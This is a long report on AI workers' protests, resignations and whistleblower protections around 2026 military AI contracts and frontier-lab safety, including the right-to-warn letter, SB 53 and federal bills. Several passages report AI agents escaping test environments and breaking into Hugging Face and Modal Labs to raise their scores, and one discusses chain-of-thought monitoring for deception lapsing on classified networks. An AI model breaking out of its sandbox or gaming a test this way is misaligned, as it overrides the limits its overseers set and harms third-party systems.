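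A second letter circulated privately at Google. In it, Turner asked Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, to do everything in his power to stop any deal that allowed surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons without human control. *The New York Times* reported more than 100 signatories, while Turner gives about 250, perhaps because the newspaper saw an earlier version. Turner had told colleagues not to share the letter outside the company, so the newspaper probably learned of it from someone who ignored the request.

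Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* reports that the signatories of another letter wanted Google, Microsoft and Amazon to reject DOD's terms and tell their workers about contracts with immigration agencies. Turner's own campaign began with Google's sales to the Department of Homeland Security, which he objected to after federal agents killed two people in January. He took up the military contracts a few weeks later.

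When Anthropic sued, 37 employees of Google and OpenAI filed a brief in its support, according to Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic*. The signatories, who included Dean, signed in a personal capacity and warned that punishing a leading AI company would harm American competitiveness. Eighteen came from Google DeepMind, and Turner says he recruited eight of those.

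This small group may have had more effect than the hundreds who signed the open letter. *The New York Times* reported in March that some officials were already wary of relying on Google because it had abandoned Maven, and that the brief added to their concern that Google might agree to a deal and then back out. Dean's seniority probably mattered more than the number of signatories. The effect was temporary, because Google and DOD reached an agreement the following month.

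### Google's classified agreement

On April 27, 2026, as negotiations neared an end, Google employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified AI work for the military. Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai* (2026) counted more than 600 signatures. At least 20 of them came from directors or vice presidents, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. The signatories argued that Google would be unable to see what happened on networks cut off from its own, and would have to trust the military not to misuse its models.

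Their demand, a ban on all classified work, went further than Anthropic's two limits. Turner thought this was the wrong place to draw the line, but he signed because he preferred it to no limit at all.

News came out within a day that Google had signed an agreement permitting the use of its AI for any lawful government purpose. Under one clause, the system "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States or for autonomous weapons that lack suitable human control. But Google has no right to veto lawful operations and must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Nolan that OpenAI's contract appeared to contain at least some guarantee against domestic surveillance that Google's lacked, though OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract.

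The eight companies in DOD's May 1 announcement on classified networks were Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Oracle, SpaceX and Reflection, a smaller AI developer. Emil Michael of DOD presented the list as a reply to Anthropic and said the department would never again depend on a single supplier. In a letter published in July (Senator Warren's office, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren warned AI companies that DOD seemed free to use their technology in harmful ways as long as it could plausibly call its conduct lawful. She said this should worry their employees as well.

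The letter to Pichai eventually gathered about 1,000 signatures, roughly 0.5 percent of Alphabet's workforce of about 183,000 at the end of 2024. That is a tenth of the share that signed the Maven letter, though opinion may have shifted less than the drop suggests. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues had heard of neither the letter nor the agreement, because Google had never clearly announced that it was negotiating. Turner learned from a group chat at 11:45 p.m. that Google had signed the agreement.

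Google's managers did not give way this time. They told staff in a memo that the company "proudly" worked with the military and would keep doing so. Nolan's sources, who include current and former employees, say workers were in a weaker position because of layoffs, automation and Google's closure of the internal forums where the Maven protest had spread. Another difference is that seven other companies had accepted similar terms, so DOD could easily have replaced Google.

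OpenAI's management was somewhat more responsive. After criticism from staff and a customer boycott, its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic". He promised to renegotiate parts of it, but OpenAI kept the contract.

Nearly all of these objections concern surveillance and autonomous weapons, as the surveys would suggest. Turner adds one closer to the concerns behind AI treaties. Developers look for signs of deception by reading a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. Turner fears that nobody trained to do this will be reading it on a classified network, which would make it easier for a dangerous system to escape notice. He argues that someone qualified should do the monitoring, but not that Google's engineers should see military secrets.

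### Resignations in 2026

At least five named people left Google or OpenAI over military work in 2026. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned in early March. She thought surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization deserved more deliberation than they had received. Turner left Google after it signed its agreement, and when he wrote his essay he knew of no one else there who had left over the deal. René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android platform, also resigned and wrote that management had lost its moral compass.

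Two more DeepMind researchers left in October. Andreas Kirsch told the BBC that Google's oversight was not meaningful or sufficient for the responsible use of AI in military and classified settings. Sofia Liguori's last day was October 20. According to EconoTimes, the BBC reported that other staff had left or were preparing to leave, but gave no total.

Liguori, an Italian engineer in London, joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on routing power through electrical grids. Biddle (2026) writes in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she began to question the company when she learned about Nimbus. She stopped working the day after news of the DOD agreement, took sick leave and holiday, and resigned almost six months later without having returned. In a farewell letter, she urged colleagues to "stay human" and said she no longer believed their technology would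 benefit society overall. Biddle contrasts her reasons with those of researchers who have quit over the risk that AI will turn against humanity.

Turner's account is the most useful for judging whether such people would also disclose secrets, and it suggests that many would be careful not to. He spent months trying to stop the agreement. He took vacation days to write a 25-page proposal for limits and oversight, approached Dean and Hassabis directly, and ended up unemployed. During the campaign he never spoke to a journalist, even off the record, because he wanted to change the company from within. In his later essay, he declines to reproduce the private letter to Dean or quote private conversations without permission, although he says this weakened his case.

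Turner's restraint is evidence for the loyalty view, since he lost his job for acting on his conscience. But he had little reason to break a confidence, because the agreement's existence and the terms he considered worst were already public. He might have behaved differently if Google had hidden the whole project.

The essay also describes how objectors fail to act together. Several senior employees had assured Turner that they would back Dean if Dean confronted Pichai. Turner did not want to depend on a larger group, because management could offer retention bonuses to a few members and leave the others unsure whether anyone else would still quit. Someone who exposed a secret program alone would avoid this problem.

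Turner is harshest about well-known people who had promised more. Dean and Hassabis both signed a 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons, and both have stayed at Google. Turner argues that supplying a model without restrictions to a military that wants such weapons amounts to supporting their development. A reasonable reply is that the agreement does not commit Google to building weapons, and that Turner cannot know what Dean said in private. The pledge, signed when nothing was at stake, was a poor predictor of who would leave, as were the stated intentions in the surveys.

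### The case for working with the military

Executives have explained their support for defense work more fully than ordinary employees have. Hassabis argues that nobody can take the survival of democratic values for granted any longer, and that AI companies therefore need to work with governments. He also prefers influence from within to fixed rules. He has said that limits set years in advance are likely to be in the wrong places, and that people who take part in the discussions can help decide safety questions when they arise. Turner replies that Hassabis's participation produced no binding limits in the April agreement. Hassabis may have prevented worse terms, but outsiders have no way to check whether he did.

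Another argument is that elected officials and the courts should decide how the military uses a lawful tool, and that a supplier that reserves a veto is taking over a public decision. Altman said it was bad for society when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike whoever is in power. Critics answer that the law has not kept up with AI. Government agencies can already buy personal data from brokers and analyze it with AI, which legal experts told Nolan could amount to lawful mass surveillance of Americans.

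Some technical leaders have even joined the armed forces. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as reserve officers to advise it on new technology. They included Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, and Bob McGrew, its former head of research. Reserve officers have a formal duty to the state as well as to any employer.

Employees who support defense work have published few statements, perhaps because they have little to protest. The older surveys suggest that many employees support it, but as with Maven, the number who did not sign the letters does not show how many do.

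Most of the critics accept some military work. Anthropic sued to remain a supplier on its own terms. Turner's proposal would have allowed missile defense, logistics and much intelligence analysis. Google's internal ethics reviewers apparently drew a similar distinction in February 2026, when the company withdrew from a $100 million DOD contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. According to records seen by Bloomberg, the withdrawal followed an ethics review, although Google officially cited a lack of resources. A secret program could probably recruit some of the people who signed letters if its managers described it as defensive.

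### What insiders revealed

Most of these acts revealed opinions, and the exceptions are mainly the work of people whose names are not public.

| Act | Type | Anything secret revealed? |
|---|---|---|
| Sit-ins at Google, 2024 | Protest at work | Nothing known |
| Vigil, interruptions and sit-in at Microsoft, 2024–2025 | Protest at work | Nothing known |
| Leak about Unit 8200 and Azure, 2025 | Disclosure | Yes, an intelligence agency's activities |
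| Union drive at DeepMind, 2025 | Collective organizing | Nothing known |
| Anthropic's rejection of DOD's terms, 2026 | Refusal by a company | Contract terms, not known to be classified |
| "We Will Not Be Divided," 2026 | Petition | No |
| Letter to Jeff Dean, 2026 | Petition, then a disclosure to the press | The letter itself, which was private |
| Court brief for Anthropic, 2026 | Public statement | No |
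| Letter to Pichai, 2026 | Petition | No, the talks had already been reported |
| Reports of Google's talks and contract terms, 2026 | Disclosure, by unknown sources | Confidential business terms |
| Records of Google's drone-swarm review, 2026 | Disclosure, by unknown sources | Confidential reasons for withdrawing |
| Liguori's sick leave and resignation, 2026 | Refusal, then exit | Nothing known |
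| Resignations of Kalinowski, Turner, Mayrhofer and Kirsch, 2026 | Exit | Opinions, and Turner's account of his campaign |

The unknown sources may not have been AI workers. Reporters covering the negotiations also spoke to current and former officials, and a government employee could have supplied the contract terms as easily as an engineer.

The fullest record of the military's dealings with AI companies came from a freedom-of-information lawsuit rather than a leak. In September 2026 The Intercept published more than 400 pages of contract documents it had obtained through the suit, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. They cover July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth up to $200 million each. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the agreements required the companies to build prototypes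 for uses ranging from logistics to what the documents call "warfighting," and to exchange information with DOD. One of the contracts concerns OpenAI's deployment on classified networks.

Many of the pages were heavily redacted. The law lets agencies withhold classified information, and they can even refuse to confirm that any records exist. A lawsuit can therefore add detail about a program the public already knows of, but it is unlikely to uncover one that the government is hiding.

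None of these accounts identifies an AI worker who disclosed classified American work in 2026. This is weak evidence that AI workers would keep state secrets, because few of the known objectors appear to have had any. DeepMind's researchers build Gemini, but the military runs it on networks they cannot see. The signatories of the April letter were complaining about this lack of visibility. A support engineer with a security clearance might know more, but might also have fewer objections to the work.

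Workers may also have made disclosures that have not become public. A worker who went to an inspector general or a congressional committee would normally do so in confidence, and a journalist might describe a source only as a person familiar with the matter. The agreements with the eight companies are also only seven months old, whereas ongoing wrongdoing in the cases that Beri and Baker studied typically lasted for years.

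In a secret program to develop a more capable AI system, the people who build the model would be harder to separate from those who use it, because the researchers would have to know at least that they were training such a system. They would therefore have more to disclose than Turner or Liguori did, but the state would have chosen them partly for their willingness to keep quiet.

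## The "right to warn" letter and the protections that followed

On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former employees of frontier labs published an open letter asking AI companies for a right to warn the public about the dangers of advanced AI. It remains the clearest statement by AI workers of when they consider disclosure justified. A few weeks earlier, news had broken that OpenAI had threatened departing staff with the loss of their shares unless they promised never to criticize the company. California has since passed a law to protect some employees who report catastrophic dangers, and members of Congress have proposed several more. These measures are meant for company employees and would give little help to someone reporting a secret government program.

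### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity that vests, or becomes theirs, over several years. Until May 2024, it asked departing employees to sign an agreement that forbade them to criticize the company for the rest of their lives. They also could not acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or later broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, according to a report by Kelsey Piper of Vox that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. Exit papers that Vox later obtained gave people 60 days to sign.

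Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as it neared artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. He refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, which put his equity at risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts that equity at nearly $2 million, about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

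This is among the largest known financial risks an AI worker has taken for the freedom to speak. Kokotajlo took it so that he could criticize OpenAI, but refusing the exit agreement did not remove his duty to keep the company's information confidential.

OpenAI backed down within days of Piper's first report. In a post reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed." Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power over former employees' equity. He may not have read them closely before signing. OpenAI also promised to release former employees from non-disparagement agreements, except those that bound both sides. Outsiders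 had trouble checking whether everyone had been told, because anyone still under an agreement could not say so.

The exit agreements were a small test of how well people keep a secret. An unknown number of employees had left on these terms before the press found out, so the threat of losing money probably kept many of them quiet. The threat stopped working once Kokotajlo refused to sign and former employees passed documents to a reporter.

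### What the letter asked for

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024) says that AI could bring unprecedented benefits but also serious harm, including human extinction if people lose control of autonomous systems. The letter argues that AI companies know a great deal about these risks that outsiders do not, have to share only some of it with governments and have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. It says that current and former employees are therefore among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but that broad confidentiality agreements prevent them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies.

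They also argued that whistleblower law would not help them, because most of it protects people who report illegal activity and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. A researcher who believed that a company was about to train a model it could not control might have had no violation to report. Sayidali and colleagues give a later example, in which an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government agency.

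An AI treaty might remove this obstacle by making secret programs that breach it a violation. However, whistleblower statutes usually refer to a country's own laws, and breaking a treaty is not automatically a crime under those laws.

The signatories asked companies to make four commitments:

- The company will not use agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
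- It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with its board, regulators and an independent organization with relevant expertise.
- It will support open criticism and let employees raise concerns with the same bodies and with the public, provided that they protect trade secrets.
- It will not retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

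### Trade secrets and public disclosure

The condition on trade secrets excludes much of what a treaty inspector would want to know. Details of a training run, a model's design or the size of a computing cluster could count as trade secrets, so an employee who kept to the third commitment could tell the public that a project was dangerous but not describe it in much detail.

The fourth commitment goes further because it covers confidential information. The signatories accepted that people should avoid releasing such information unnecessarily and should first use an anonymous process for reaching the board, regulators and an independent organization, if an adequate process exists. Until a company creates such a process, they wrote, employees "should retain their freedom to report their concerns to the public." They did not specify who would decide whether a process was adequate or had failed.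 In practice, the employee would have to decide, and the company or a court might disagree.

The same reasoning could justify exposing a secret national program. If complaints go to officials who answer to the government running the program, a worker could conclude that no adequate process exists and that going public is legitimate. But the signatories were asking companies for permission, and a government is very unlikely to let workers publish classified information. They also treated regulators as allies against the companies and did not discuss what employees should do if the government was responsible for the danger.

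The signatories revealed very little. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the press coverage was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggests that the signatories' agreements may have prevented them from saying more. Alternatively, they may have had nothing more dramatic to report, or may have decided that a request for general rights would be more persuasive without a scandal attached. An outsider cannot tell which explanation is right, and only the first would mean that the signatories were holding back something important.

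### Who signed, and who withheld their names

Eleven of the 13 signatories had worked at OpenAI, and the other two had ties to Google DeepMind.

| Employer and status in June 2024 | Signed by name | Signed anonymously |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, current | 0 | 4 |
| OpenAI, former | 5 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind, current | 1 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind, former | 1 | 0 |

All four current OpenAI employees who signed withheld their names, while most of the former ones gave theirs. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had previously worked at Anthropic, was the only current employee of any lab to sign by name. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

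OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023 and grew quickly afterward, so the four who signed were at most about 0.5 percent of its staff. At DeepMind, Nanda was one of several thousand employees. A month earlier, about 5 percent of DeepMind's staff had signed an internal letter against military customers. The comparison is rough because the earlier letter circulated among colleagues, whereas nobody has reported how many people the organizers of the right to warn letter approached. They may have asked only a few they trusted. The low number suggests that few employees were ready to join a public campaign, even anonymously, but it does not show that the others disagreed with the letter.

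According to the letter, some signatories feared retaliation because of past cases in the industry. A current OpenAI employee could lose their job, future payouts and the goodwill of colleagues. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-leader of Google's ethical AI team, described whistleblowing as "you and you alone" against a rich company with hostile lawyers, according to the San Francisco Public Press (2025). Google fired Mitchell after she protested the dismissal of her colleague Timnit Gebru, and she had feared she would never work in technology again. The newspaper also reports that AI whistleblowers who signed the letter or testified to Congress have continued their careers. But most of those who gave their names had already left the companies they were criticizing, so their experience is weak evidence of what would have happened to the four.

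An anonymous report is much more useful to a treaty inspector than an anonymous signature. The names of the four anonymous signers would have made the letter more credible, but a tip about a hidden data center can be useful without a name if inspectors can check it.

### William Saunders's testimony

William Saunders, one of the named signatories, later testified before a Senate subcommittee on September 17, 2024. He had spent three years at OpenAI, some of it on the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. He resigned that February and announced that he was leaving, but answered "no comment" when someone asked why.

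William Saunders told senators that AGI could plausibly arrive in as little as three years and that nobody knew how to ensure it would be safe (*Written Testimony of William Saunders*, 2024). He said OpenAI had repeatedly put release ahead of careful testing. He also warned that its newest system, o1, was the first to show steps toward biological weapons risk, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat.

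In his most revealing statement, Saunders said that for long periods while he worked at OpenAI, vulnerabilities would have let him or "hundreds of other engineers" bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. Companies do not normally announce such weaknesses. He gave senators enough to understand the problem but no technical details that a thief could use, and he described past weaknesses without claiming that any remained open. His recommendations were also moderate: a clear point of contact for insiders, legal protection for whistleblowers, third-party testing and an independent oversight body.

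Saunders also told the Senate subcommittee about the exit agreements. He had refused to comment in February, and OpenAI then gave up its non-disparagement terms before he testified in September. This supports the circumstances view, but he may also have grown more worried, or more willing to speak once others had, and one case is not enough to separate these influences.

Kokotajlo and Saunders are still among the best evidence for the conscience view. They gave up well-paid jobs over a danger they expected to affect everyone, and Kokotajlo accepted that he would probably lose most of his family's wealth. Both also stayed largely within the rules, so people like them in a secret program would probably look for an official they could lawfully tell before considering the press or a foreign inspector. Their record does not show what they would do if every lawful option failed, because in 2024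 they had a free press, a sympathetic Senate subcommittee and a company sensitive to bad publicity.

### California's law

California was the first state to pass a law with whistleblower protections written for frontier AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. In late January 2026, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have done so, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI).

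SB 53 protects employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" when they report a specific and substantial danger to the public, even if nobody has broken a law. It protects other employees only when they report a legal violation, but it creates new violations for them to report, such as making false statements about catastrophic risks or failing to tell the state about a serious incident. It does not protect contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behavior.

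The danger must also involve a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. That incident must involve an AI model helping someone create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The Institute for Law & AI points out that an employee may struggle to tell whether a new kind of risk meets this threshold, and that under New York's older law a serious danger to even one person can be enough.

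Under SB 53, employees may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or certain colleagues. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported a problem and inform their directors every quarter. The law does not explicitly protect employees who go to the public. It therefore would not have protected the people who signed the right to warn letter, because they addressed the public and many of them no longer worked for the companies.

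Critics say SB 53 gives a misleading impression of broad protection. The San Francisco Public Press found that early drafts covered any employee, contractor, board member or officer, but amendments between September 2 and 5, 2025, narrowed the group. The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, said he could not recall why the changes were made, and his staff would not say who had asked for them. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower coverage as a balance. He argued that if too many people had protection, some would use it unfairly against companies or expose trade secrets.

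The text of SB 53 protects safety staff who warn of a danger before it causes harm, although the newspaper also concludes that the law mostly fails to protect people who give such warnings. Safety staff need only "reasonable cause to believe" that a catastrophic danger exists. The criticism of who qualifies is stronger, because the law is vague about who belongs to the protected group. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the group could include anyone who works on information security or only a few members of a safety team, and that courts may have to decide.

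California can fine a company no more than $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, while other violations of SB 53 can cost up to $1 million each. The employee can also sue. If they show that their report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove that it would have acted the same way without the report. But according to an article in Tech Policy Press, ambiguities in the law are likely to make such lawsuits long and expensive.

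SB 53 gives almost no protection to someone who wants to report a secret federal program. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government." A program that broke a treaty might not be lawful, but an employee would have to risk their career on that argument. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and an AI developer, so DOD could probably override the protections by writing secrecy terms into an agreement. Federal secrecy law would apply in any case.

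*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that California's SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. For whistleblowers, New York relies on its existing labor law, which protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. That law covers more people and more dangers than SB 53, but a state law cannot authorize anyone to reveal federal secrets.

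### Federal proposals

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) in May 2025 with five colleagues from both parties. It would address the right to warn letter's main legal complaint by protecting people who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if no one has broken a law. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, who could report to a regulator, the attorney general, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress or a manager.

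Under the bill, a worker who suffered retaliation could get their job back, twice their lost pay, and compensation for other losses. Companies could not make employees sign away these rights or take disputes to private arbitration first. In a statement titled *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, the Senate Judiciary Committee announced that 22 groups had endorsed the bill.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but identify several gaps. A worker may have to show that a company failed to "appropriately respond" to a danger, and the company could cite almost any response as a defense. The bill does not mention equity, although losing it was the threat that mattered most at OpenAI, and case law on unvested equity is unsettled. The bill also would not cover researchers at independent organizations that test models for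 the labs, and would not expressly stop an employer from using a foreign worker's visa against them.

Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI fired a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination, which she denies. Gitau and colleagues suggest that courts presume retaliation whenever an employer punishes someone within 90 days of their report, unless the employer can show otherwise.

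They also want the bill to protect public disclosure if official channels have failed or would be futile, or if a serious danger is imminent. This is close to the fourth commitment in the right to warn letter. The bill lacks this protection, so it would cover the cautious first steps the signatories favored but not public disclosure, their last resort.

The bill could help some people who work on a government program. An engineer at a frontier lab with a secret DOD contract would still have a private employer, and could in principle report a national security danger to a member of Congress. But the bill protects only a "lawful act" and does not mention classified information. If secrecy law forbade the engineer to give that member details, the bill would not make the report legal. The bill also defines an employer as a person or business engaged in commerce, which probably excludes federal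 laboratories and intelligence agencies. It does not protect talking to a foreign inspector.

Other proposals from 2026 have similar limits. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which was still before Congress in early December. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft, has its own whistleblower terms. It would also freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). That could put parts of SB 53 on hold. In October, three House members introduced a bill to protect whistleblowers at workplaces that the Federal Trade Commission oversees, according to Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026).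 The commission regulates businesses, so the bill would do little for someone inside a government agency.

### European rules

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive goes further than SB 53. It covers contractors, former employees and shareholders as well as current staff, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that it extends to family members. It also protects some public disclosures, for example when the authorities did not act on an earlier report or the public faces imminent danger. The right to warn letter called for protection of public disclosures, but American proposals have left it out. The EU's AI Act applies the directive's protections to people who report breaches of the act.

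The directive does not cover secret state programs either. It leaves national rules on classified information in place, and the AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes. The directive also does not cover DeepMind's staff in London, because the United Kingdom has left the EU.

### What is in force in December 2026

No known federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers. In August, a legislative tracker from the law firm Steptoe (2026) listed only one enacted federal AI law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent.

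| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Whom it protects | Would it cover a report on the government's own program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Safety staff at frontier AI developers, and other employees who report violations | Very unlikely |
| New York labor law | In force | Employees who report violations or serious dangers | Very unlikely if the program is classified |
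| EU whistleblower directive | In force | People who report breaches of EU law at work | Not if the information is classified |
| US laws for federal contractors' staff | In force | Employees of contractors and subcontractors | Possibly, through official channels |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Proposed | Current and former AI employees and contractors | Possibly, for company staff who report lawfully |
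| Great American AI Act | Draft | AI company insiders | Unclear |
| Bill for workplaces under the Federal Trade Commission | Proposed | Current and former employees | Unlikely |

The laws for federal contractors come closest to covering work on a secret program, although Congress did not write them with AI in mind. Gitau and colleagues describe a 2013 law that protects employees of contractors and subcontractors who report wrongdoing. An AI worker at a frontier lab might qualify if the lab was working for the government. Separate channels and restrictions for classified information limit what such a worker could report and to whom.

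Congress may soon strengthen these laws. Congress.wiki's *Record* (2026) shows that the Senate has passed a bill to protect contractors' employees when a federal official orders retaliation against them. This would matter in a secret program, where the government, rather than the company, could be pushing to punish a whistleblower. The House debated the bill on November 30 but postponed its vote, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026).

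The Trump administration has been considering a large expansion in federal agencies' use of non-disclosure agreements with their employees, according to *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs* (Wagner, 2026). Virginia Democrats responded in September with a bill that would let federal whistleblowers sue if an agency disciplined them for breaking one. OpenAI has given up its most restrictive agreements, but an AI worker who left it for a government project could be joining an employer that is considering wider use of NDAs.

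## Resignations over AI safety

Since 2024 a small number of researchers have left OpenAI and Anthropic and said publicly that the companies were not handling the dangers of advanced AI responsibly. Most feared losing control of very capable systems, so their motives resemble those of someone who might expose a secret program more than the Maven or Nimbus protesters' motives do. But most of what they made public was opinion, and many colleagues who share their fear have stayed.

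### Departures from 2024 to February 2026

Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, on which Saunders also worked. He resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." His announcement drew about 6 million views, according to the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). By July 2026 he was working at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors.

Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, also left in 2024 and then founded AVERI, an independent organization that aims to audit AI companies' procedures, tests and safeguards. He explained his thinking to *New York Magazine*, which published interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in October 2026. According to *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, a summary of the interviews in the Chinese newsletter 不懂经 (2026), Brundage believes that companies should not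 evaluate themselves. He gave up an insider's access to information and now seeks the access that a company grants to an auditor. Such access can reveal a good deal about a willing company but very little about a program whose owners deny that it exists.

In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma resigned as head of Anthropic's safeguards research team and published the letter he had sent to his colleagues. He listed his work on defenses against AI-assisted bioterrorism and on one of the first AI safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. He was much less clear about why he was leaving, and Gizmodo mocked the letter's vagueness. He warned that humanity's wisdom must grow as fast as its power to affect the world. Sharma planned to study poetry and return to the United Kingdom, according to The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of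 Global Crises*. A person in his job would normally know confidential details about how terrorists might misuse a model, but he is not known to have revealed any.

*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that Sharma was one of several safety researchers who publicly left OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week. Two other Anthropic researchers, Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta, left a few days before him. Researchers change jobs often, so a departure is not evidence of an objection unless the person gives a reason.

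### The July 2026 letter

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face and at least one other company, Modal Labs, to get a higher score, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that OpenAI had paused training its models. Around the same time, Anthropic announced that its models had also broken out of tests and entered real computer systems.

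A week after OpenAI's announcement, more than 1,000 employees of frontier labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier." *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, in the newsletter thezvi, reproduces the text. The signatories wrote that AI could make the world dramatically better, but warned that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. Progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Society might need more time, they wrote, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone together. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and political methods to "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI development becomes automated, but did not call for an immediate slowdown.

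According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of his co-founders; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend.) OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, which later reached 1,324 signatures (Willison).

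On the first evening, Andrew Trask compared the signatures with each company's staff numbers on LinkedIn.

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatories on July 28 | Staff on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

These shares are rough because some signatories, such as recruiters and salespeople, are not AI workers. The Google signatories also include people from outside DeepMind, such as a security officer at Google Cloud, so the true share at the lab is lower. Even so, hundreds of current OpenAI employees signed this letter, including the company's chief scientist, whereas only four signed the right to warn letter in 2024.

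Part of the explanation is that signing had become much safer. In a copy of the list made on July 28 by the GitHub user akrolsmir (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026), 267 of the 1,134 signatories, or about 24 percent, were anonymous, compared with about half of the early signatories of the letter supporting Anthropic against DOD. Employees have little to fear from signing a statement that their chief executive has signed, which fits the circumstances view. More surprisingly, almost a quarter still hid their names. Some may have feared future employers, harassment by strangers or visa trouble, and others may dislike publicity.

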